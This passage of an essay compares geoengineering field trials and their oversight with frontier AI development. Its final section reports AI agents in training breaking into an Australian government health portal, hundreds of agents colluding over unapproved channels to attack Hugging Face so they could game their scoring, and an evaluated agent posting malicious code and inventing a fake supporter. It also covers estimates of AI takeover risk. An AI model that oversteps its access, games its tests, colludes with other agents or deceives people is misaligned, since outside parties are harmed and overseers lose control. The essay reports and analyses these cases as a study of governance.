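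The deeper disagreement was about which questions had to be settled before an experiment could proceed. The SCoPEx team had told the committee that no single project should have to settle whether deployment is ethical or who should decide on it, because research would then have to halt. The letter replied that the technology's risks were so extraordinary that society had to settle such questions first. It said there were "no acceptable reasons" for conducting SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else, and that the research must not advance without "full, global consensus".

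On 31 March the company called off the flight, noting that scientists were divided over geoengineering. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the committee had also advised postponing it so that people in Sweden, including the Saami, could be heard first. The research team supported the suspension. In Goering's *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech* (2021), Keith called the cancellation a setback and said the test could move to the United States.

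Earlier consultation might have produced a calmer discussion, but it probably would not have won consent. The Saami Council had taken no position on geoengineering before February 2021, and first heard of the flight from people who opposed it. But its vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, later described its reaction as instinctive, because the idea of managing sunlight went against the Saami view that people should adapt to nature. More discussion of the flight's equipment would not have answered that objection.

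The consultation in Sweden never took place. The team suspended its work by August 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he had stopped pursuing the experiment (Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*). Scientific American attributes this to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents, while Keutsch said that it was time to pursue other research and that the field had changed. The opposition clearly stopped the Kiruna flight, but the team could have looked for another site over the next three years, so its own loss of momentum probably also contributed to the experiment's end.

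#### What the committee thought went wrong

Committee members published an account of their difficulties in *Science* in August 2024. They argued that this kind of research needs standard or central rules set before a project begins, because a committee created for one experiment has to invent its procedures while debating the case. A former chair gave a more personal account in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, published on Legal Planet.

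The former chair's main regret was that the committee first met several years after SCoPEx began. The committee therefore could not influence early choices, and outsiders suspected that Harvard had created it to justify the experiment. The committee and the scientists also struggled over who should lead the public engagement. The scientists' team lacked the social science expertise to lead it, and the former chair thought future projects should have as much of that expertise as technical skill.

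The committee's final report recommended that engagement start as early as possible, involve social scientists, avoid assumptions about what local people will worry about, and include a plan for responding to their concerns. These recommendations would address much of the Saami Council's criticism of the procedure. They do not cover what happens if people listen to the researchers and still refuse.

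### Alameda

On 2 April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington switched on a sprayer aboard the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. The machine blew a mist of fine sea-salt particles along the flight deck, where instruments measured them. The team wanted to know whether the sprayer could produce particles of the right size for brightening clouds, and did not try to change any clouds.

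City officials learned about the experiment from the press after it had started. In early May they told the museum to stop the spraying, which they said violated the ship's lease with the city. They also hired consultants, who found no measurable health risk to people in the surrounding area.

In June the city council unanimously rejected the experiment anyway. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that residents worried about their health and a lack of transparency. One person at the meeting accused the organisers of going "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny" until the equipment was running. The former SCoPEx chair thought the experiment was well designed and responsible but respected the vote, and attributed it partly to the lack of genuine engagement.

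The city council had a vote largely because the city was the ship's landlord. It might not have had one if the researchers had rented a private pier or sprayed from a vessel offshore.

| | SPICE | SCoPEx flight at Kiruna | Alameda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | 150 litres of water | Nothing | Sea-salt mist |
| Who could approve it | The research council, as funder | The Swedish Space Corporation, as operator, after Harvard's committee | The city, as landlord |
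| Who stopped it | The funder delayed it, then the researchers cancelled | The corporation, after Saami and environmental groups objected and the committee advised delay | The city council |
| Physical risk | Trivial, according to reviewers and critics | None identified beyond those of an ordinary balloon flight | No measurable health risk |

### Whether a harmless trial needs wide consent

Opponents of these trials mostly object to what might follow them. Eleven campaign groups told Swedish ministers in February 2021 that the real danger of the Kiruna flight lay in a slippery slope towards deployment and "not in the research itself" (Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021)). Some astronomers had raised much the same concern in 1961 about the first belt of copper needles.

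A research project could lead to deployment because it creates equipment, patents and careers that depend on further work. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, whom Stilgoe and colleagues quote, warned in 1996 that research often leads "unreflectively" to development. The campaign groups added that the prospect of an emergency technology gives polluters an excuse to delay cutting emissions, which could do harm even if nobody deploys the technology.

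These trials were openly parts of a sequence. SPICE's balloon was a one-twentieth scale model, and the Kiruna flight was meant to prepare for a release of particles. In 2025 E&E News published records showing that the Alameda researchers had hoped to follow their deck test with an attempt to brighten clouds over an area of ocean larger than Puerto Rico. Critics were right that more tests were planned, but a larger test is still far from deployment. Research can also weaken the case for deployment, as the LOHAFEX experiment did for fertilizing the Southern Ocean with iron.

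Researchers answer that ignorance is also dangerous. In *Start Research on Climate Engineering*, Long, Loy and Morgan (2015) expected that governments or companies might try climate engineering as warming grew worse, and argued that understanding any technique well would take decades. If a desperate government began spraying particles in 2050, it would be better to know beforehand how they affect ozone. Small outdoor experiments could supply some of that knowledge, but learning how rainfall responds to years of cooling would require something close to deployment.

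The researchers also argue that restrictions fall on the wrong people. *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) contends that burdensome rules discourage responsible scientists, while careless operators work out of sight. The timing of one case fits this argument. An American start-up began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, while SCoPEx was waiting to consult people in Sweden. But nothing suggests that a SCoPEx flight from Kiruna would have stopped the company. Mexico's government stopped it by announcing a ban, so rules can reach careless operators too.

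#### Exempting small experiments

In 2013, Edward Parson, a lawyer, and Keith suggested that governments ban experiments with a discernible effect on the environment for the time being and let very small ones go ahead freely. The climate scientist Alan Robock preferred to limit experiments to the laboratory. All three trials would probably have passed Parson and Keith's test for small experiments, and the Kiruna flight would have passed because it would have had no measurable effect.

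Stilgoe and colleagues doubt that the public would accept such limits, because people's objections to SPICE had nothing to do with its size. This is a good prediction about politics, but it does not show that a size limit is a bad rule. Regulators in many fields exempt minor activities that some people dislike.

A rule based on purpose has its own defect, because scientists can describe the same work in different ways. Around the time of SPICE, the E-PEACE project ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation. The experiment was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its scientists presented it as climate science, and it attracted much less attention than SPICE. If only experiments labelled geoengineering need public consent, researchers have a reason to avoid the label.

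#### Whose consent counts

Local consent suits an experiment with local effects. In 2020 Australian researchers tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef with the agreement of the Manduburra, the area's traditional owners, who sent an observer. Oksanen contrasts this with the failure to consult the Saami about the Kiruna flight, and concludes that Indigenous peoples can grant or deny such research legitimacy. The two experiments also differed in purpose. The Australians hoped to protect the reef next to the test site, while the Kiruna flight offered no particular benefit to the people living under it.

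The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for "free, prior and informed consent" to certain projects that affect them. In *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment highlights the complex questions about geoengineering and consent*, Cooper explains that lawyers read this either as consultation, which often amounts to just providing information, or as a transfer of part of the decision to the people concerned. Cooper thinks that information alone may not be enough when the technology is so uncertain.

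Even the stronger reading covers only the people near the site. If the fear is that a test will lead to deployment, a farmer in India who depends on the monsoon has as much at stake as a herder in Kiruna. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* recommends that researchers also engage people well beyond the test area who may reasonably see a small trial as a step toward deployment.

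Researchers can also ask another town after one refuses, which creates a local version of the unilateralist's curse. If ten towns could host a trial and each has an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 89%.

The Saami Council's demand for global consensus would close that gap, but even harmless trials would be unlikely to win approval. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless trial, at least one would refuse about 86% of the time. The council might accept that result, since it opposes the technology altogether, but the rule is too strict for anyone who wants some trials to go ahead.

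O'Loughlin and Visioni take nearly the opposite approach in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (2025). They would judge a trial by its scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency, in a continuing discussion among solar geoengineering researchers that funders could also use. Unlike a size limit, their test would catch a safe but pointless experiment. But it leaves most of the judgment to people who work in the field and may share their colleagues' optimism about it.

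Shuchi Talati, who served on the SCoPEx committee and now runs a non-profit that works on geoengineering governance, wants a more formal arrangement. She told Mongabay that the biggest problem was the lack of any coordinated structure for approving small field experiments (*Geoengineering gains momentum, but governance is lacking, critics say*, 2024). A body with that role could give researchers a predictable answer and let critics object before an experiment is scheduled. It would still have to decide how much weight to give people who reject geoengineering altogether.

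Scientists may conclude that being open about their experiments does not help them. After the SCoPEx test flight in Sweden was cancelled, David Keith said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The former chair of the SCoPEx advisory committee feared that others would draw the same lesson. The Alameda experiment is a reason not to draw it. The city found out within hours of the first spray and rejected the experiment, even though its own consultants considered it safe.

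## Private companies and public funders: who controls geoengineering now

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He asked nobody for permission. The researchers at Kiruna and Alameda had needed a launch company or a landlord that could refuse them, but Iseman used materials that anyone can buy. His balloons carried no monitoring instruments, so he could not tell whether the gas reached the stratosphere.

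### Make Sunsets

Later that year Iseman founded a company, Make Sunsets, to sell "cooling credits". Each credit pays for one gram of sulphur dioxide, which the company says offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Much of that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so offsetting the tonne for a hundred years would take about a hundred credits.

By April 2025 the company had reported more than 124 releases. *Sunset Makers* (2025), a blog post, repeats its claim that each launch offsets thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the company's own rate, that means at least two kilograms of gas per balloon. A SCoPEx flight would have released less than one kilogram. But 124 balloons with two kilograms each would carry only about 250 kilograms, far too little to have a measurable effect on global temperature. Mount Pinatubo released nearly 80 million times as much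 in 1991.

Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that Iseman had not notified the government or obtained the consent of nearby communities, and it cited the non-binding biodiversity decision of 2010. The company stopped launching in Mexico and released its next balloons in Nevada a few weeks later.

Under a 1971 American law, anyone who tries to modify the weather in the United States must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which keeps the reports but cannot refuse permission. NOAA's rules also cover gases or particles released to change how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. The first report is due at least ten days before the activity starts, and failure to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

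In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded to know where Make Sunsets launched its balloons and where it got the gas, information NOAA could have requested under the reporting law. EPA complained that the previous administration had known about the company since 2023 and done nothing. In its letter to the founders, EPA (2025) said it was evaluating whether the Clean Air Act applied to them. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, told SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, that the act "doesn't squarely apply" and offers no clear way to regulate the launches.

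According to *Sunset Makers*, the company answered in May that it had complied with the reporting law and told the aviation authorities about each flight. It launched three more balloons on 30 October. EPA had promised further action "as necessary", but no order to stop the launches is publicly known. The company may run out of money before any such order comes. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left.

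### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli and American company founded in 2023, wants to sell governments a system for cooling the planet. It would make reflective particles, spray them from aircraft and monitor them as they fall. The company has raised $75 million, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). In a 2023 presentation, it told potential investors that full deployment could begin as soon as 2035 and bring in about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking, but its investors still need a buyer for the technology.

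Until May 2026 Stardust kept the composition of its particles secret, and scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study them. It then published six papers, most of them written with university researchers, and said it was seeking patents. The particles are spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive. They are half a micrometre across, close to the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter sunlight efficiently. A second version has a core of calcium carbonate. Scientists know much more about sulphate than about these particles, and SRM360 notes many open questions about how well they would work and what other effects they might have.

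The company's outdoor work is less clear. In a September 2024 report cited by Undark (2025), Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations official who advised Stardust, said the company planned to test particles in the stratosphere over the following year. No such test is known to have taken place. The 2023 presentation also mentioned earlier low-altitude experiments with "test particles", which the public learned about only in 2025, from *Politico*. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company says these experiments were checks of measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. Stardust also planned to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet and expose the particles to it there, without releasing any. By May 2026 the company had no plans for outdoor tests, and in June, according to WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026), it was still testing in the laboratory.

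Yanai Yedvab, Stardust's chief executive, has invited outsiders to judge the technology against the company's published safety requirements and ethical principles. Shuchi Talati, the former SCoPEx committee member, told Hiar that Stardust "cannot create their own principles and then applaud themselves for following them". Other scientists can now check the May papers for mistakes, which partly addresses her objection. But Stardust decided what to disclose and when, and no outside body could have made it disclose anything earlier.

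### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research, roughly the same amount as Stardust has raised. It divides the money among 22 teams, many of which do only modelling, laboratory work or governance research. ARIA (2024) said it would consider the programme a success even if every approach proved infeasible, whereas Stardust's investors would be unlikely to see that outcome as a success.

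The programme includes five outdoor experiments. As of September 2026, only one had begun with ARIA funding, according to the agency's *Exploring Climate Cooling*.

| Experiment | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pump seawater onto winter ice so that it freezes and thickens, over 0.1 square kilometres at first | Began in January 2026; first season finished |
| Cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef | Spray seawater into the air | Continues earlier Australian trials; no ARIA-funded test yet |
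| BrightSpark, Britain | Electrically charge a patch of fog the size of a tennis court | Three possible sites; approval sought for winter 2027–28 |
| REFLECT, Britain | Spray seawater in bursts of 5–10 minutes | Not before 2028, and only with further funding |
| Mineral dusts in the stratosphere | Carry milligrams up on a glider and bring them all back | Still looking for a site |

ARIA has not announced dropping any of the five. In April 2026, *Exploring Climate Cooling*, a progress report by the programme's director (Symes, 2026), listed BrightSpark, REFLECT and the glider as still in the first phase of planning. The British teams must meet local people, let them help design the experiment, and publish independent environmental and legal assessments before they can ask for approval.

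ARIA limits an experiment to an area about 10 kilometres across and its effects to 24 hours. The agency cites modelling in which even very large disturbances within 10 kilometres made no significant difference at the scale of British weather systems, which are about 1,000 kilometres across. Effects may last longer than 24 hours if the team has a practical way to reverse them. The Arctic trial presumably relies on this exception, since thickened ice lasts for months.

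#### How the Arctic trial won approval

An oversight committee of outside experts examines each outdoor experiment. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025), the committee can refuse a plan on first review. If the team resubmits a revised plan, the committee can only advise, and ARIA's leadership decides. ARIA appoints the members and pays them £575 a day, whatever they recommend. They include Talati and Jack Stilgoe, who studied SPICE. The chair, Piers Forster, declared that his university receives money from the programme.

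On 9 December 2025 the ARIA Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the Arctic trial if it complied with the law and respected Indigenous rights. The committee also asked ARIA to seek consent from two larger Inuit organisations, one Canadian and one international, and suggested that ARIA "could consider postponing" if they had not agreed by the start date. It accepted that the experiment was small, but was concerned that one of the groups involved, Real Ice, said its mission was to "prove and scale" ways of preserving sea ice.

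Ilan Gur, the chief executive, approved the funding nine days later. In his reply (ARIA, 2025), he said he was satisfied that the communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, where the work would take place, had consented. He told his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the two larger organisations before the experiment started and to work towards their consent over time. The local communities therefore had to consent, while the organisations representing Inuit elsewhere only had to be consulted. The experiment began in January, which left little time for that consultation over Christmas.

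Gur was paying for the experiment he approved, the same conflict of interest the German ministry had with LOHAFEX. But he was not the only one to approve it. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* includes screening reports from the Nunavut Impact Review Board and licences from the Nunavut Research Institute, both in the territory where the work took place. It also includes the committee's letter and Gur's reply, so readers can see where he departed from the advice. Neither Make Sunsets nor Stardust has published anything comparable from a reviewer who could have said no.

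Some critics oppose the whole programme. A report carried by Geoengineering Monitor argues that ARIA's fast-moving approach to technology could harm ecosystems and human rights, and that geoengineering research might speed up environmental damage. Symes replies that without open evidence, governments or companies may deploy these technologies with no meaningful public scrutiny. Both risks are plausible, and a well-run ice trial does not show which is greater.

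### Attempts at wider rules

In February 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, to create an expert group on solar geoengineering. The group would have gathered information on risks and possible benefits, with no power to approve or forbid anything. African governments and several others feared the group would make the technology look acceptable, and wanted the text to move towards banning its use. The United States preferred to leave scientific assessment to the UN's climate panel. Switzerland withdrew the proposal, five years after the United States and Saudi Arabia had blocked a similar one.

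The governments that wanted a ban had a position similar to a campaign that Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and his colleagues had started in January 2022. Their proposed non-use agreement would commit governments to five things: no public money for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments on their territory, no patents, no deployment, and no support for it in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers signed in support. The first commitment alone would leave development to companies, but all five together would stop Stardust's business as well as ARIA's trials, though only in the countries that joined.

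American states have gone further than any international body. In 2024, Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air "with the express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida made it a felony in 2025, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Louisiana passed a ban the same year. Many supporters of such bills believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals, but there is no evidence of this. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that some of the bills prohibit "weather modification", which people often confuse with solar geoengineering.

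The bans give states the power to refuse experiments, but they are crude. They make no exception for a university that wants to release a kilogram of chalk, though its lawyers could argue that a test too small to change the temperature lacks the forbidden purpose. The bans also apply only within each state, so they restrict a public university in Florida, which cannot easily move its laboratory, more than Make Sunsets, which can drive its balloons to another state.

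Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced a bill in Congress in July 2025 for a nationwide ban with similar penalties, but it is not known to have passed. In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment but supported careful research. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reported that by November 2026 countries still had not agreed on who would decide whether to use the technology. The agency had funded three simulated crises in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other actors. In all three, the players failed to agree on rules for putting particles in the stratosphere. They used the unclear distinction between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments.

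### Which government can stop a company

The duty of due diligence binds governments, not companies. If a company's own government does not act, other countries can only complain to that government or try to sue it, and neither step prevents the company from launching a balloon.

Suppose a company registered in one country wants to release a tonne of particles from an aircraft registered in a second, taking off from a third. Any of the three governments could probably stop it through its control over companies, aircraft or airports. But if one refuses, the company may be able to register or take off somewhere else, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too. Mexico's ban protected Mexican airspace, but the balloon launches moved to Nevada.

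The problem is less severe for full deployment. Cooling the planet with Stardust's method would take millions of tonnes of particles, and *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". A company can therefore run small experiments if one government tolerates them, but powerful governments would have to fund deployment or at least tolerate it.

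### Whether strictness drove the work to companies

The dates fit the theory that objections to open trials pushed geoengineering into private hands. The Kiruna flight was called off in March 2021, Iseman launched his first balloons a year later, and Stardust was founded in 2023. In September 2022 Andrew Lockley, an independent British researcher, released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon in a project called SATAN. The known releases of sulphur dioxide meant to test or achieve stratospheric cooling have come from people outside the universities and public agencies that held reviews.

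The timing is weak evidence that these disputes led to private geoengineering. No company attempted stratospheric geoengineering until ten years after SPICE's cancellation in 2012, and Planktos tried to sell ocean fertilization in 2007, before most of the disputes. Iseman has said that Neal Stephenson's science fiction novel *Termination Shock* partly inspired him. Rising temperatures and willing investors could explain Stardust even if Harvard's critics had no influence on it.

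Open research has also grown, and private money has added to public research without replacing it. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* lists 14 completed, planned or cancelled projects, and only Make Sunsets and Stardust are commercial ventures. Poulin, in *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*, reports that publicly funded cloud-brightening work on the Great Barrier Reef was still under way in late 2025. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss climate interventions, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

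There is better support for a narrower version of the theory, which is that cancelled trials produce no data, so companies can end up knowing things that their critics and potential customers do not. In SCoPEx, a Harvard team would have released calcium carbonate and published the results. Stardust now proposes a particle with a calcium carbonate core, and the best evidence on it comes from papers the company arranged. The particle's silica shell changes the chemistry, so Harvard's results would have only partly shown how it behaves. ARIA's glider may supply some of the missing data, because it is due to expose limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate, and the agency's teams have pledged to publish their results.

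## How far frontier AI resembles these experiments

AI models can affect outsiders during training and testing, even though a training run looks more like a laboratory study than a nuclear explosion in space because it takes place in a data centre and produces a file of numbers. In June and July 2026, AI agents in training and testing at OpenAI broke into computers belonging to the Australian government and another company. OpenAI had not released the models mainly responsible.

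The table separates training, internal use, public release and the release of a model's parameters (also called weights) because they carry different risks and only the last cannot be undone.

| Activity | Where the effects fall | How well experts can forecast them | Can anyone undo it? | Can outsiders detect it? | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in space | Satellites of every country, some equipment on the ground | To within a factor of ten at best in 1962 | No, but the radiation fades over days to years | Yes, within minutes | Two governments |
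| West Ford | Orbit and the night sky | Well for loose needles, badly for clumps | No, but sunlight cleared most loose needles in about three years | Barely, without an announcement | One government |
| Stratospheric trials | Mostly near the release | Well, for small releases | Rarely necessary, since small effects soon vanish | Rarely, without an announcement | Universities, public agencies, small companies |
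| AI training run | The data centre, unless agents reach a network | Poorly for specific abilities | The developer can delete the model but not its outside effects | The building, but not the run | A few large companies |
| Internal use and testing | Any computer the agents can reach | Poorly, especially for many agents together | The developer can stop the agents | Seldom | The same companies |
| Public release | Wherever users and their targets are | Partly, from tests and earlier models | The developer can withdraw access | The release, but little of the use | The developer, then its users |
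| Release of weights | The same, outside the developer's control | Worst, because others can alter the model | No | The release, but not the copies | The developer once, then anyone with suitable hardware |

### Training runs

In the Australian case, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, dates the breach to 19 June. The agent retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records.

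OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the incident happened during "internal training and evaluation". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A model with a network connection can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders before its release than after.

Outsiders had almost no way of detecting the breach, so Australia depended on OpenAI for the facts, much as the West Ford astronomers had depended on Lincoln Laboratory. A radio observatory in Peru picked up electrons from Starfish Prime within minutes, but the Australian agency that runs the portal learned of the breach from an email 83 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and wrote to the agency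 on 10 September. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff saw it about a day and a half later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, a statement it later corrected.

Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier training needs such large and expensive infrastructure that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. An aerial photograph may show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

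An AI model's effects are harder to forecast than the radiation belt was. In 1962 a reviewer could have estimated the belt's strength from the bomb's yield. Belfield notes that people often discover what an AI model can do only after training, or even after deployment. A reviewer in June 2026 could not have predicted that an agent studying health spending would attack this portal, but could have asked whether the agent could break into computers and whether it could reach any. If both answers were yes, the developer could have cut the connection, whereas nobody could have contained Starfish Prime. In this respect a training run is closer to a high-risk biological experiment. Belfield compares training runs to such experiments and to rocket launches, both of which need a regulator's approval beforehand.

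### Testing and internal use

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

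Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together they got further than any could have alone, so a test of one agent would have been a poor guide to what hundreds might do.

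The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the scope and could remove non-public information. The researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from any exceptions marked in the report. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. This inquiry was more open than anything the planners of Argus offered, but it came after the damage and at the company's invitation.

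Other developers have had similar trouble. According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had disclosed comparable incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways.

Even a reviewer's test can cause harm. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public website. When a person who maintained the code obstructed it, the agent invented a supporter to argue its case. A scientist reviewing the plans for Starfish Prime could not have set off the bomb by accident, but someone reviewing an AI model has to run it, and so needs containment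 as good as the developer's.

### Public release and release of weights

The effects of a public release reach users wherever they are, and anyone they harm. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot reverse an attack that a user has already completed. Forecasts are somewhat better at this stage because the developer has test results and experience with earlier models, but users try things that testers never thought of. The release is public, but usually only the developer can see what people do with the model.

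A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the copies remain even if the developer deletes the original file. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. Someone could download it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, although training it might have taken months.

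Copies of a model's published weights do not decay, whereas sunlight eventually cleared most of the loose West Ford needles and electrons leak out of a radiation belt. The danger may still decline as people fix the software flaws the model can exploit. Publishing weights also has a benefit, because independent researchers can examine the model without asking the company's permission.

Theft could make an unreleased model just as hard to recall. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that they could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought better security would take at least months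 to build.

### Whether the risk is planetary

The 2026 break-ins harmed people outside the companies, and in Australia's case outside the country, but the known damage was limited. The claim that AI endangers the whole planet depends on something much larger, which Christiano calls an AI takeover. As he defined it in a Toronto lecture in November 2026, AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and even an American president could not stop them (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

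Christiano called the risk high within three years. He told an interviewer that the risk for the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but said he spoke as a private citizen. According to Constantin, he also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, and admitted that few people shared that view.

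Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said at the same event that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to ensure it stayed under control. Field reports the reasoning behind both warnings. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from adopting its developers' goals. As models become more capable, they get better at raising the score in unintended ways, and their work becomes harder for people to check.

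The Hugging Face attack fits the first part of this argument closely, since the agents attacked an outside company to get a passing score. It supports the rest less well. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and an agent that breaks rules to finish a task is still far from one that could hold power against governments trying to remove it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Two of the three had set out a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment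 Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as a separate species.

They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote for one of their tests, but Christiano was impressed by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. These observations are compatible because a proof is much easier to check than the value of a research paper. The disagreement is partly about which kind of skill a takeover would need. Outmanoeuvring governments for years looks open-ended. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. The gap is therefore little reason to worry less about attacks like those of 2026.

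Slow organizations can also increase the danger, because defenders have to wait for a hospital or ministry to reform itself while attackers do not. Services Australia, the agency behind the Medicare portal, took five days after OpenAI's email to confirm that the flaw existed. Such delays are a good argument for putting resilience at the centre of policy, as Kapoor and colleagues propose. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour preparing society for them over relying on alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) or restricting who has them. Telstar's designers similarly gave the satellite tougher solar cells. That kind of preparation works against many separate attacks, but would help much less against the kind of takeover Christiano describes.

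Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a harsher critique in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They trace the fear of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call its survival a scandal. That origin is a reason to examine the fear carefully, but it cannot show that the fear is unfounded.

Christiano's 10% is a personal judgment, not the output of a tested model. If twenty frontier training runs in a year contributed equally and independently to that risk, each would carry a risk of about 0.5%. If Christiano had overestimated a thousandfold, each would still carry about 5 in a million. Under the American rule for nuclear spacecraft, a launch goes to the president's office when the chance of giving anyone more than 25 rem exceeds 1 in a million, and a takeover would be vastly worse than that. So a person can think Christiano badly mistaken and still want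 someone other than the developer to review a frontier run. Such a review would be difficult because the reviewer would be trying to detect a risk of a fraction of a percent in a single run.

### Where the comparison fails

The benefits of AI are much larger and more widely shared than those of a needle belt. If people other than the sponsor gain *G*, the experiment is worthwhile when *B* + *G* > *H*, where *B* is the sponsor's gain and *H* is the expected harm. A $10 billion gain to the sponsor cannot by itself justify an expected harm of $100 billion, but the experiment becomes worthwhile if everyone else gains $120 billion. Refusing it would then cost the world $30 billion, and at least $20 billion of that would fall on people other than the sponsor. Even after the Medicare breach, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said of AI that "we want to seize the benefit whilst mitigating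 the risks". The world would therefore lose more by giving every country a veto over AI than it would have by giving every country a veto over West Ford.

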